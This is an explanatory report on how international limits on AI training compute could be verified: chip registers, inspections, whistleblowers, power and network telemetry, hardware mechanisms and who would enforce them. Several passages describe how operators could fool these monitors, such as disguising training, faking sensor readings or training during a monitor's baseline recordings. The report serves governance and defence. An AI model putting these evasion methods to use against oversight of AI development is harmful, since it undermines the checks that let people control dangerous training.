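*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that a verifier, the state or body doing the checking, would have to establish that declared work is what the developer claims, that all use of known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Enforcing MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would require finding much smaller collections of chips.

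### Finding the chips

Chips are easiest to track from the factory, because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. TSMC could record each chip's serial number, and every later holder could report each transfer, from the server assembler to the final buyer. If a distributor reports shipping 1,000 chips and the buyer reports receiving 900, inspectors can start by asking both about the missing 100. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global register of this kind, along with checks on buyers' identities and on chips' locations after sale.

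Companies already hold much of this information in their invoices, but sharing it would reveal how many chips each customer, including armed forces, has bought. For chips already sold, officials would have to rebuild their history from old records, which become less reliable each time someone resells a chip. If the world has about 15 million H100-equivalents, even records that missed only 0.1% of them would leave 15,000 unaccounted for, enough to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two days if they were all in one place.

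Officials could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a message from a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. The chip would need a secret key that its owner can't copy, or another machine could answer for it. This method can show that a chip has probably left a country, but it can't identify the building the chip is in.

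Power use and satellite images can reveal large sites, like those in Epoch AI's data, without the owner's cooperation and regardless of which chips are inside. But a picture of cooling equipment doesn't show whether the servers are for AI, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Utilities' meter readings are more exact, but they reveal a customer's business patterns and don't cover power generated on site.

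These clues disappear as clusters get smaller. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the table uses the same price per chip for larger clusters.

| H100s | Price of the chips | Site power | Racks of 16 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 22 kW | 1 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 MW | 63 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 14 MW | 625 | 3 days |
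| 714,000 | $22 billion | 1,000 MW | 45,000 | 1 hour |

A gigawatt site is hard to hide because it needs its own substation and years of planning. But sixteen H100s fit in one rack and draw about as much power as a fast car charger, so satellite images and electricity bills wouldn't distinguish them from a small business. MIRI would therefore look for the largest clusters first. Missing one small cluster does limited damage, because it would take years to complete a banned run. Missing many is more dangerous if they have the same owner, since about 60 clusters of 16 working together could finish in a month.

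### Inspections and people who know

Inspectors can count chips, read their serial numbers and compare both with the register. This works on any chip and needs no new technology. MIRI would also allow "challenge inspections", which let officials visit suspected but undeclared sites. States would have to open buildings to foreign inspectors, who might see military equipment or the layout of a company's newest systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or computing capacity can reveal strategic information.

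Inspectors wouldn't have to open every rack to find a large breach. If they check n racks at random and a share f of them contains unregistered chips, the chance of finding at least one is:

- 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 100 of a site's 10,000 racks are illegal, inspectors who check 300 racks at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one illegal rack. If only one rack is illegal, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to stop a company from hiding a large cluster inside a declared data centre, but a poor way to enforce a limit as low as 16 chips.

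Staff can tell officials about hidden sites and about what the chips at known sites are doing. Baker and colleagues consider gathering this information through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All three have precedents and could start without new hardware. Staff may know a company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues favour whistleblower programmes that accept only reports on narrow subjects and do not make them public.

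Nobody knows how well these programmes would work for AI, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, a project known to 100 people would have an 87% chance of exposure, and one known to five people about 10%. Real staff wouldn't decide independently, since a government could choose them for their loyalty and threaten their families. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other side's consent, but may be unable to show their evidence to other members of an agreement without revealing how they got it.

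### Declarations and cloud records

Once officials know where the chips are, the easiest way to learn what the chips are doing is to have developers declare the model, code, data and expected total FLOP for each run. Declarations work with any hardware, and regulators already rely on them for duties such as those in the EU's AI Act. But a dishonest developer can leave out a run, so officials need other methods to check the declarations.

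One test, compute accounting, compares the work a developer declares with the amount its chips could have done. For example, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the developer declares 9 × 10^24, the remaining 1.4 × 10^24 would be enough for a run that MIRI wants to ban. But if the chips reached only 35% of their peak speed, the total would be about 9.1 × 10^24 and almost nothing would be missing. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of utilisation among the unsolved research problems.

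When developers rent chips, cloud companies' billing data can provide an independent record of who rented how many and for how long, though not of what they did with them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would check the notification before granting access. Airlines and banks already verify their customers for governments in similar ways.

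This system needs no new hardware and could start with chips already in use. It exposes customers' plans to officials, which companies may resist. It also provides no independent check on a developer that owns its data centres. A customer could avoid the system by renting from a company in a country outside it.

### Experiments on telling training from inference

Power monitoring relies on physical differences between training and inference. In both, the model makes predictions, but training also calculates how to adjust the parameters and then changes them in a step called the optimiser update. The speed of this update depends more on the chip's memory speed than on how fast it does arithmetic, so the power drawn changes from one phase of training to the next.

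In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used sensors already built into NVIDIA chips. They took nine readings a second apart, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, then learned to distinguish training from other work. In five rounds, the researchers disguised training in new ways and retrained the program to detect it.

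The readings don't directly expose a model's parameters or data, so most commercial secrets stay protected. A cloud company could use them on existing chips to monitor its customers. They are much weaker evidence when the company being checked runs the hardware, because its own software could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that a regulator would need tamper-proof sensors, signed readings and protected monitoring software.

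An external probe avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 language models, 25 other kinds of work and four kinds of disguised training. The optimiser update showed up as a brief dip in power and was especially recognisable. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%.

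The probe works on chips already sold and doesn't rely on the operator's readings. But the verifier would need physical access and probably a continuous presence at the site, and a large data centre might need very many probes.

Both experiments taught a program what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded permitted work and flagged anything that didn't resemble it, so a verifier doesn't have to anticipate every disguise. On the test day, this method detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

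The method depends heavily on honest recordings of the permitted work. Forgetting to record one kind of permitted work usually causes constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to accept training and give no warning. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days and later run known training to check that the monitor still reacts. The operator would also have to declare every kind of work, which is much harder for a cloud company with thousands of customers than for a site that runs one model.

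A meter on the whole site would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. When many chips train one model, they compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, which gives the site's power use a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for this rhythm with a method adapted from sonar, which can follow it even as it speeds up and slows down. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. They had no measurements from a real site, so they tested the method on simulated power data.

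| Experiment | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected when new to the program | 3.06% of 30-second windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Part of the 3% overall error |
| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows detected | All windows detected | One in 8.8 hours |
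| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | 87% of runs caught within a day | 1% of five-minute windows |

Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. At an error rate of 3.06%, a site running only inference on 100,000 chips would produce about 3,000 false flags in any 30-second window. A site meter with a 1% error rate would raise about three false alarms a day. Verifiers can reduce these numbers by waiting for repeated flags. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day of readings, only 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent sites set off an alarm.

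Kimpson recorded only one alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms in the half hour when it was generating text, but that is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. The model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

An alarm also doesn't prove a violation. Kimpson's monitor reacts to any undeclared work, including ordinary scientific computing, and the site meter can react to other loads with a regular rhythm. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. Under a limit that allows small runs, an inspector who detects training also has to know how much computation the run used.

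Reinforcement learning could make the distinction between training and inference less useful. Like inference, it spends much of its time generating outputs. The two experiments with current probes used ordinary fine-tuning instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary may become unreliable as training and inference methods converge and as developers get more capability from inference. The monitor could still look for parameter updates, but these might be a small part of the signal.

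### How much work a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that energy use alone gives only a weak limit on how much computation took place. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where they are stored and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these, and a power meter measures only the total energy used.

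The largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading would allow is:

- hidden operations = (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Overhead energy covers things such as cooling and idle chips. As an invented example that ignores overhead, suppose a developer declares 10^24 operations that could plausibly take between 0.8 and 1.2 picojoules each. Even if they take only 0.8, the verifier has to accept an energy reading consistent with 1.2. The difference would power another 8 × 10^23 operations at 0.5 picojoules each, if the chips had time to perform them.

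On NVIDIA A100 chips, a meter couldn't rule out hidden work of up to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. This is an upper bound, but the researchers also showed that an operator could hide at least 41%.

The worst-case bound fell to 5.9% when the verifier could repeat the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted other restrictions. But if the same figure held for 100,000 H100s, the hidden share could still perform 10^24 FLOP in about two days. A meter could therefore help enforce a strict training limit, but not on its own.

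### Network traffic and repeated training

Chips that train one model together have to exchange results, so their network traffic is also useful evidence of training. A simple monitor can measure how much data passes between chips, using existing hardware and revealing little about the content. Rahman and Tajdari found that traffic helped their program detect at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several chips.

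A network tap copies the data itself, so a verifier can compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some taps to chips already in use, though the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around the chips. Rival states would have to agree on the design of every tap, because a tap could capture a company's model and send it to a competitor. Nobody yet has a tested method for proving from this traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

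A verifier can also repeat part of a declared training run. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data and code used between them. The verifier chooses some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each one and checks whether the result matches the copy at the end. Small differences are normal, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Repeating 1% of a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about 35 hours at 40% utilisation.

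This test works with chips already sold, but it exposes what a developer most wants to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest running it on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses neutral data centres that rival states build and guard together. The test can show that declared training took place but not that the developer trained nothing else, so it has to be combined with compute accounting. Researchers also still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool the test.

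### Functions built into chips

A chip could record its own work more exactly than any outside sensor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses three functions: metering computational activity, recognising training from the pattern of chip use, and checking particular properties of the work. For example, a check might confirm, without revealing the model or its data, that a run stayed below a FLOP limit.

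Some of the necessary technology already exists. Recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which protects code and data from the machine's owner while the chip is processing them. A developer and an inspector can use it to run a test they have both approved without showing each other their private data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that confidential computing probably can't withstand every attack by a state, and reports that experts strongly disagree about more ambitious functions. Some expect these to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach mass production, while others think a version rival states could rely on is impossible.

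The chip is hard to secure because the suspected cheater has it. A state with a well-equipped laboratory could open it and try to change its circuits. Other states might also suspect the manufacturer's government of adding a backdoor. Baker and colleagues say insecure chips might have to be replaced, so these functions would do little for most chips already sold.

In a growing industry, new chips with better security could soon provide most of the world's computing power. A moratorium on new data centres or chip sales would slow that change, and inspectors would have to work with the old chips for longer. A government that wants both a moratorium and more secure chips could let owners replace old chips with secure ones of the same total capacity.

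### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a Compute Pause Button, a set of laws, records and chip functions that would combine many of these methods.

The first part is technical and would let chips enforce the rules themselves. A chip could stop after a set number of operations or require a new licence before continuing. Its design could also limit how many other chips it can exchange data with at high speed. The second part is tracking chips and buyers, and the third is law, including export controls and quotas on chip production.

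One proposal compares enforcing a compute limit to collecting tax. The limit corresponds to the tax rate that legislators set. Licensed chips would refuse illegal runs before they started, much as employers withhold tax from wages. Inspectors would later examine chip records, as auditors look for unpaid tax. An expert panel would lower the limit when new models reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute.

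The plan's main strength is that one method can catch what another misses. If someone smuggles chips past the register, for example, those chips might still need a licence to run. But chips already sold have no such licensing function, and by the plan's own account the technical part isn't ready. The plan compares its three parts to the legs of a tripod, which falls if one is missing. This comparison overstates how hard it would be to start, because a register, identity checks and export controls could all begin without new chips.

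### Who would do the checking

A national agency would be the quickest to set up. It could order companies to hand over records, enter buildings with a warrant and punish false reports. Those powers are enough to enforce a domestic limit, but foreign governments would have little reason to believe the agency's findings. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

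MIRI would give control to a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. Each country would keep using its own intelligence agencies, so neither would have to trust the other's reports. MIRI expects most other countries to join, partly in return for security and access to AI for permitted uses. It would put pressure on those that refused. It thinks a deal between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

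This arrangement reflects who has the most power over AI, and each leading country has a strong reason to look for cheating by the other. Smaller countries might object to admitting inspectors from a council they have no seat on. MIRI also acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian control.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate the agreement. Companies would report their computation to a national agency and the international one. Eventually their chips would send the figures directly to both the international agency and the company that holds the chips. Countries that stayed out would face export controls, while members could get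 technical help managing their AI systems.

An international agency could give smaller countries more of a say, and they might accept its findings more readily than those of two rivals. But it would need skilled staff whom both the United States and China would trust near their most valuable computers. Direct reporting would depend on secure chips that most owners don't yet have. In the meantime, national agencies could collect the records while international inspectors checked a sample of sites.

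The choice matters even more if the inspecting body can also switch off chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no government could use the system against its rivals. But if both the United States and China had to approve, either could block action against its own data centres.

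## The same six cases under each rule

Inspectors can only enforce what a rule covers, and the main rules cover different things. The table applies each of four rules to the same six cases.

For New York's order, the comparison assumes that every new site is in the state and needs a discretionary state permit. It treats the federal construction bill and MIRI's draft as if they were in force. The MIRI column covers only the limit on chip clusters, because the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP belongs in the last column. An asterisk marks a result that depends on undefined or unclear wording.

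| Case | New York's 50 MW pause | Federal construction bill | MIRI's cluster limit | Training limit (10^24 or 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 60 MW ordinary cloud site with air cooling | Stops it* | No effect* | No effect* | No effect |
| 1 GW AI campus under construction | Depends on its permits | Stops it | Allows it, with monitoring | No effect |
| Existing AI campus about to start a 10^26 FLOP run | No effect | No effect | Allows the run, with monitoring | Forbids the run |
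| New 100 MW site used only for inference | Stops it | Stops it | Allows it, with monitoring | No effect |
| One run over two linked existing campuses | No effect | No effect* | Allows the run, with monitoring at both | Forbids the run |
| University fine-tuning an open-weight model on 64 H100s | No effect | No effect* | Requires registration and monitoring | No effect* |

### The ordinary cloud site

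New York's pause covers commercial cloud sites whether or not they run AI, but a 60 MW site is close enough to the threshold that the outcome could depend on which power use is counted. The developer could argue that the order counts only the computing equipment, which would use about 40 to 50 MW here. Officials would probably count the cooling too and pause the project.

The federal bill doesn't affect the site as long as no rack can receive 20 kW and the customers' AI work isn't "at scale". A single rack with two eight-H100 servers would bring the whole site under the bill. That rack alone would still be within MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

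The result under MIRI's draft depends on what counts as an AI chip. The draft defines AI chips as specialised ones, but MIRI's commentary applies the limit to any chips that someone could configure to train or run AI. Ordinary processors can do both, though slowly. The site would have at least 4,000 racks, so each rack would need only 0.4% of an H100's speed to take the total above the limit. Under the commentary's reading, inspectors would have to monitor almost every large data centre in the world. MIRI seems to accept some of this burden, since it expects some monitored sites to have nothing to do with AI. It would allow less intrusive checks at those sites.

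### The half-built campus

The 1 GW campus could be partly legal in New York. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) says the order has no exemption for projects already under construction. The pause covers permit applications that the state had not declared complete before 14 July. A developer with every permit for the first 500 MW could finish that half, but would have to wait to build the second if its air permit application was still incomplete.

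The legislature's bill would probably let the whole campus continue, because construction has already begun.

A town can act sooner than the state. In June 2026, East Fishkill's town board passed a three-year moratorium that blocked a proposed 1 GW data centre, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026). WAMC also reports that Governor Hochul has suggested developers pay host communities $1 million per megawatt. For this data centre, that would be $1 billion, compared with about $22 billion to fill it with H100s at 2025 prices, so the payment alone probably wouldn't deter a developer.

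The federal bill would stop the campus regardless of its permits, because construction may not "proceed". MIRI's draft treaty would let the builders finish, but the campus might stand partly empty because the treaty's technical body would have to approve chip deliveries, and the United States and China could jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Owners would also have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

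### The large training run and the inference site

Neither construction rule affects the 10^26 FLOP run, because the developer has nothing left to build. The federal bill would matter only if the developer had to install more chips first, which would probably count as upgrading. MIRI's cluster limit alone would also allow the run, but the developer would have to register the chips and let inspectors monitor the run.

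A training limit forbids the run, but officials would have little time to stop a developer who started anyway. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would pass 10^24 FLOP after seven hours and 10^25 after three days. This is a good reason to require approval before training begins, as MIRI's draft does.

The results are reversed for the inference site. A training limit doesn't affect it, because running a finished model doesn't change its parameters. Both construction rules would stop it, even if its owner never trained anything there. The U.S. Senate text covers the "development or operation" of AI models, so an air-cooled layout that avoids the physical test would help only if a court decided that 71,000 H100s were not "at scale".

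The owner could quickly switch the site to training. Those 71,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about ten hours if the network between them was fast enough. MIRI's draft would therefore let the technical body restrict the speed of the links between chips. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster links than inference, so slow links could leave a site able to serve users but not to train large models. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken this restriction.

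### One run at two campuses

Suppose the run uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, split equally between the two campuses. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would forbid the run because it applies to the total, even though each half is below the limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, each half would be illegal even on its own.

MIRI's cluster definition includes distant chips that work together, but this makes little difference here because each campus is already far above 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors at the two campuses would have to compare records, because an inspector who saw only one campus's total of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP might conclude that the developer was obeying a 10^25 limit.

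The federal bill doesn't affect the run if the campuses already have a fast enough link. If the developer has to install new networking equipment, that might count as "upgrading", which the bill doesn't define. The campuses might also be "otherwise connected sites" and therefore legally a single data centre, but that would make little difference because each is large enough for the bill to cover it separately.

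### The university

The university's 64 H100s draw about 90 kW, far below both construction thresholds, and New York also exempts education. The federal bill's use test has no minimum size, but a court probably wouldn't consider 64 chips to be "at scale". If one did, the university could keep using its cluster but couldn't upgrade it.

MIRI's draft would affect the university much more, because its cluster is four times the limit. The university would have to register its chips and probably move them to a shared site, while the owner of a 1 GW campus could keep its chips where they are.

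Much of the university's fine-tuning would still need no approval. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on one billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than five hours' work for this cluster. Longer runs would reach MIRI's training limits:

- 64 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- 10^22 FLOP, where approval becomes necessary: 4.5 days
- 10^23 FLOP, the limit for post-training: 45 days
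- 10^24 FLOP, the limit for new models: 15 months

The university could therefore exceed the post-training limit over a summer, but it would need more than a year to exceed the limit for new models.

Under a simple training limit with no separate rule for post-training, the result depends on whether the law counts the original developer's computation. Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the law adds the university's work to that total, a limit of 10^24 FLOP forbids any fine-tuning, while a limit of 10^25 allows more than four years of it. If the law counts only new computation, the university can fine-tune the model for 15 months before reaching the lower limit.

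### A cluster limit that makes a training limit checkable

A training limit is the only one of the four rules that forbids the 10^26 FLOP run, but on its own it relies heavily on developers to report their training. A cluster limit helps inspectors know where to look, but it doesn't forbid any training. MIRI's draft combines the two. Owners would have to put every large group of chips in a monitored site, where inspectors could check for banned training. Anyone training elsewhere within the cluster limit would have too few chips to complete a banned new run in a reasonable time.

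The developer planning the 10^26 FLOP run would then have to ask for approval, and inspectors would refuse. If it started without asking, inspectors already at the campus could notice the training from its power use or network traffic. The same checks would apply at both linked campuses.

The training limit and the cluster limit have to match. A government that preferred a training limit of 10^25 FLOP could raise the cluster limit to 160 H100s and keep the two-year delay that MIRI's figures provide. The university could keep its 64 chips without supervision. But 160 H100s would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 18 days, with no inspector there to notice. The government would have to give up that limit or find another way to enforce it.

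Even with matching limits, this combination leaves several gaps:

- **Dangerous inference.** The 100 MW inference site could lawfully run a model that helps to design more powerful AI. MIRI thinks it is much harder to detect dangerous uses of an existing model than to detect the training of a new one. In August 2025 it judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but that was before Astra. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on running a model would still allow the site if it used H100s, which would peak at about 7 × 10^19. With Rubin chips, the site would exceed the cap if it ran a single model at full speed.
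- **Open defiance.** A government could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. If it had a finished 1 GW campus full of H100s, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about four days. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice before a country withdraws, but a government that wanted to cheat could ignore this. Other members could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the site. They would have to act very fast.
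- **Countries outside the agreement.** MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. This would do little about chips that outsiders already had.
- **Better methods.** Developers could still get more capability from each FLOP unless restrictions on research worked.

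MIRI considered destroying the chips to reduce the danger from open defiance. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild its AI industry, which would give others time to intervene. MIRI decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI and it thinks monitoring is feasible. This trade-off is reasonable only if the other members are prepared to act within days.

### A construction halt while a training limit is set up

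A construction halt could also keep developers from adding a great deal of computing capacity during the one or two years that MIRI expects an agreement on a training limit to take. It would stop the half-built campus and the inference site, so inspectors would eventually have fewer places to monitor.

But the 10^26 FLOP run and the run at two campuses could go ahead during the halt. A campus with 100,000 H100s could complete about 12 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and a later training limit couldn't remove the resulting models.

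A government could reduce this risk by introducing a temporary training limit alongside the halt. Developers would have to declare large runs in advance, and cloud companies could check some of those declarations against their own records. The limit could start at the size of the largest run so far and fall as inspectors gained access to more sites. It would be easier to evade than a fully monitored limit but would make the largest new runs illegal during the wait.

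MIRI similarly suggests registering chips in stages. Owners of data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have to declare their chips within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within another 30 days. The 1 GW campus would be in the first group if it already had its chips, the inference site would be in the second, and the university would come much later. MIRI warns that these stages could give governments more chances to hide chips.

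The federal construction bill would allow its halt to end without any limit on training. Sanders's separate bill to ban superintelligence would pause advanced AI development. To combine the two measures, Congress would have to pass both bills or write one law that kept the construction halt in place at least until officials could enforce the training limit.

A halt could also obstruct the monitoring that is meant to follow it. Suppose 5% of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents were in small clusters that had to move. At 1.4 kW each, those 750,000 chips would need about 1 GW of data-centre capacity, and the federal bill would forbid building a new AI data centre in America to hold them. Even fitting power probes or network taps in an existing data centre might count as "upgrading". The law would need exceptions for monitoring equipment and for sites that hold relocated chips, provided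 the relocation adds no computing power overall.
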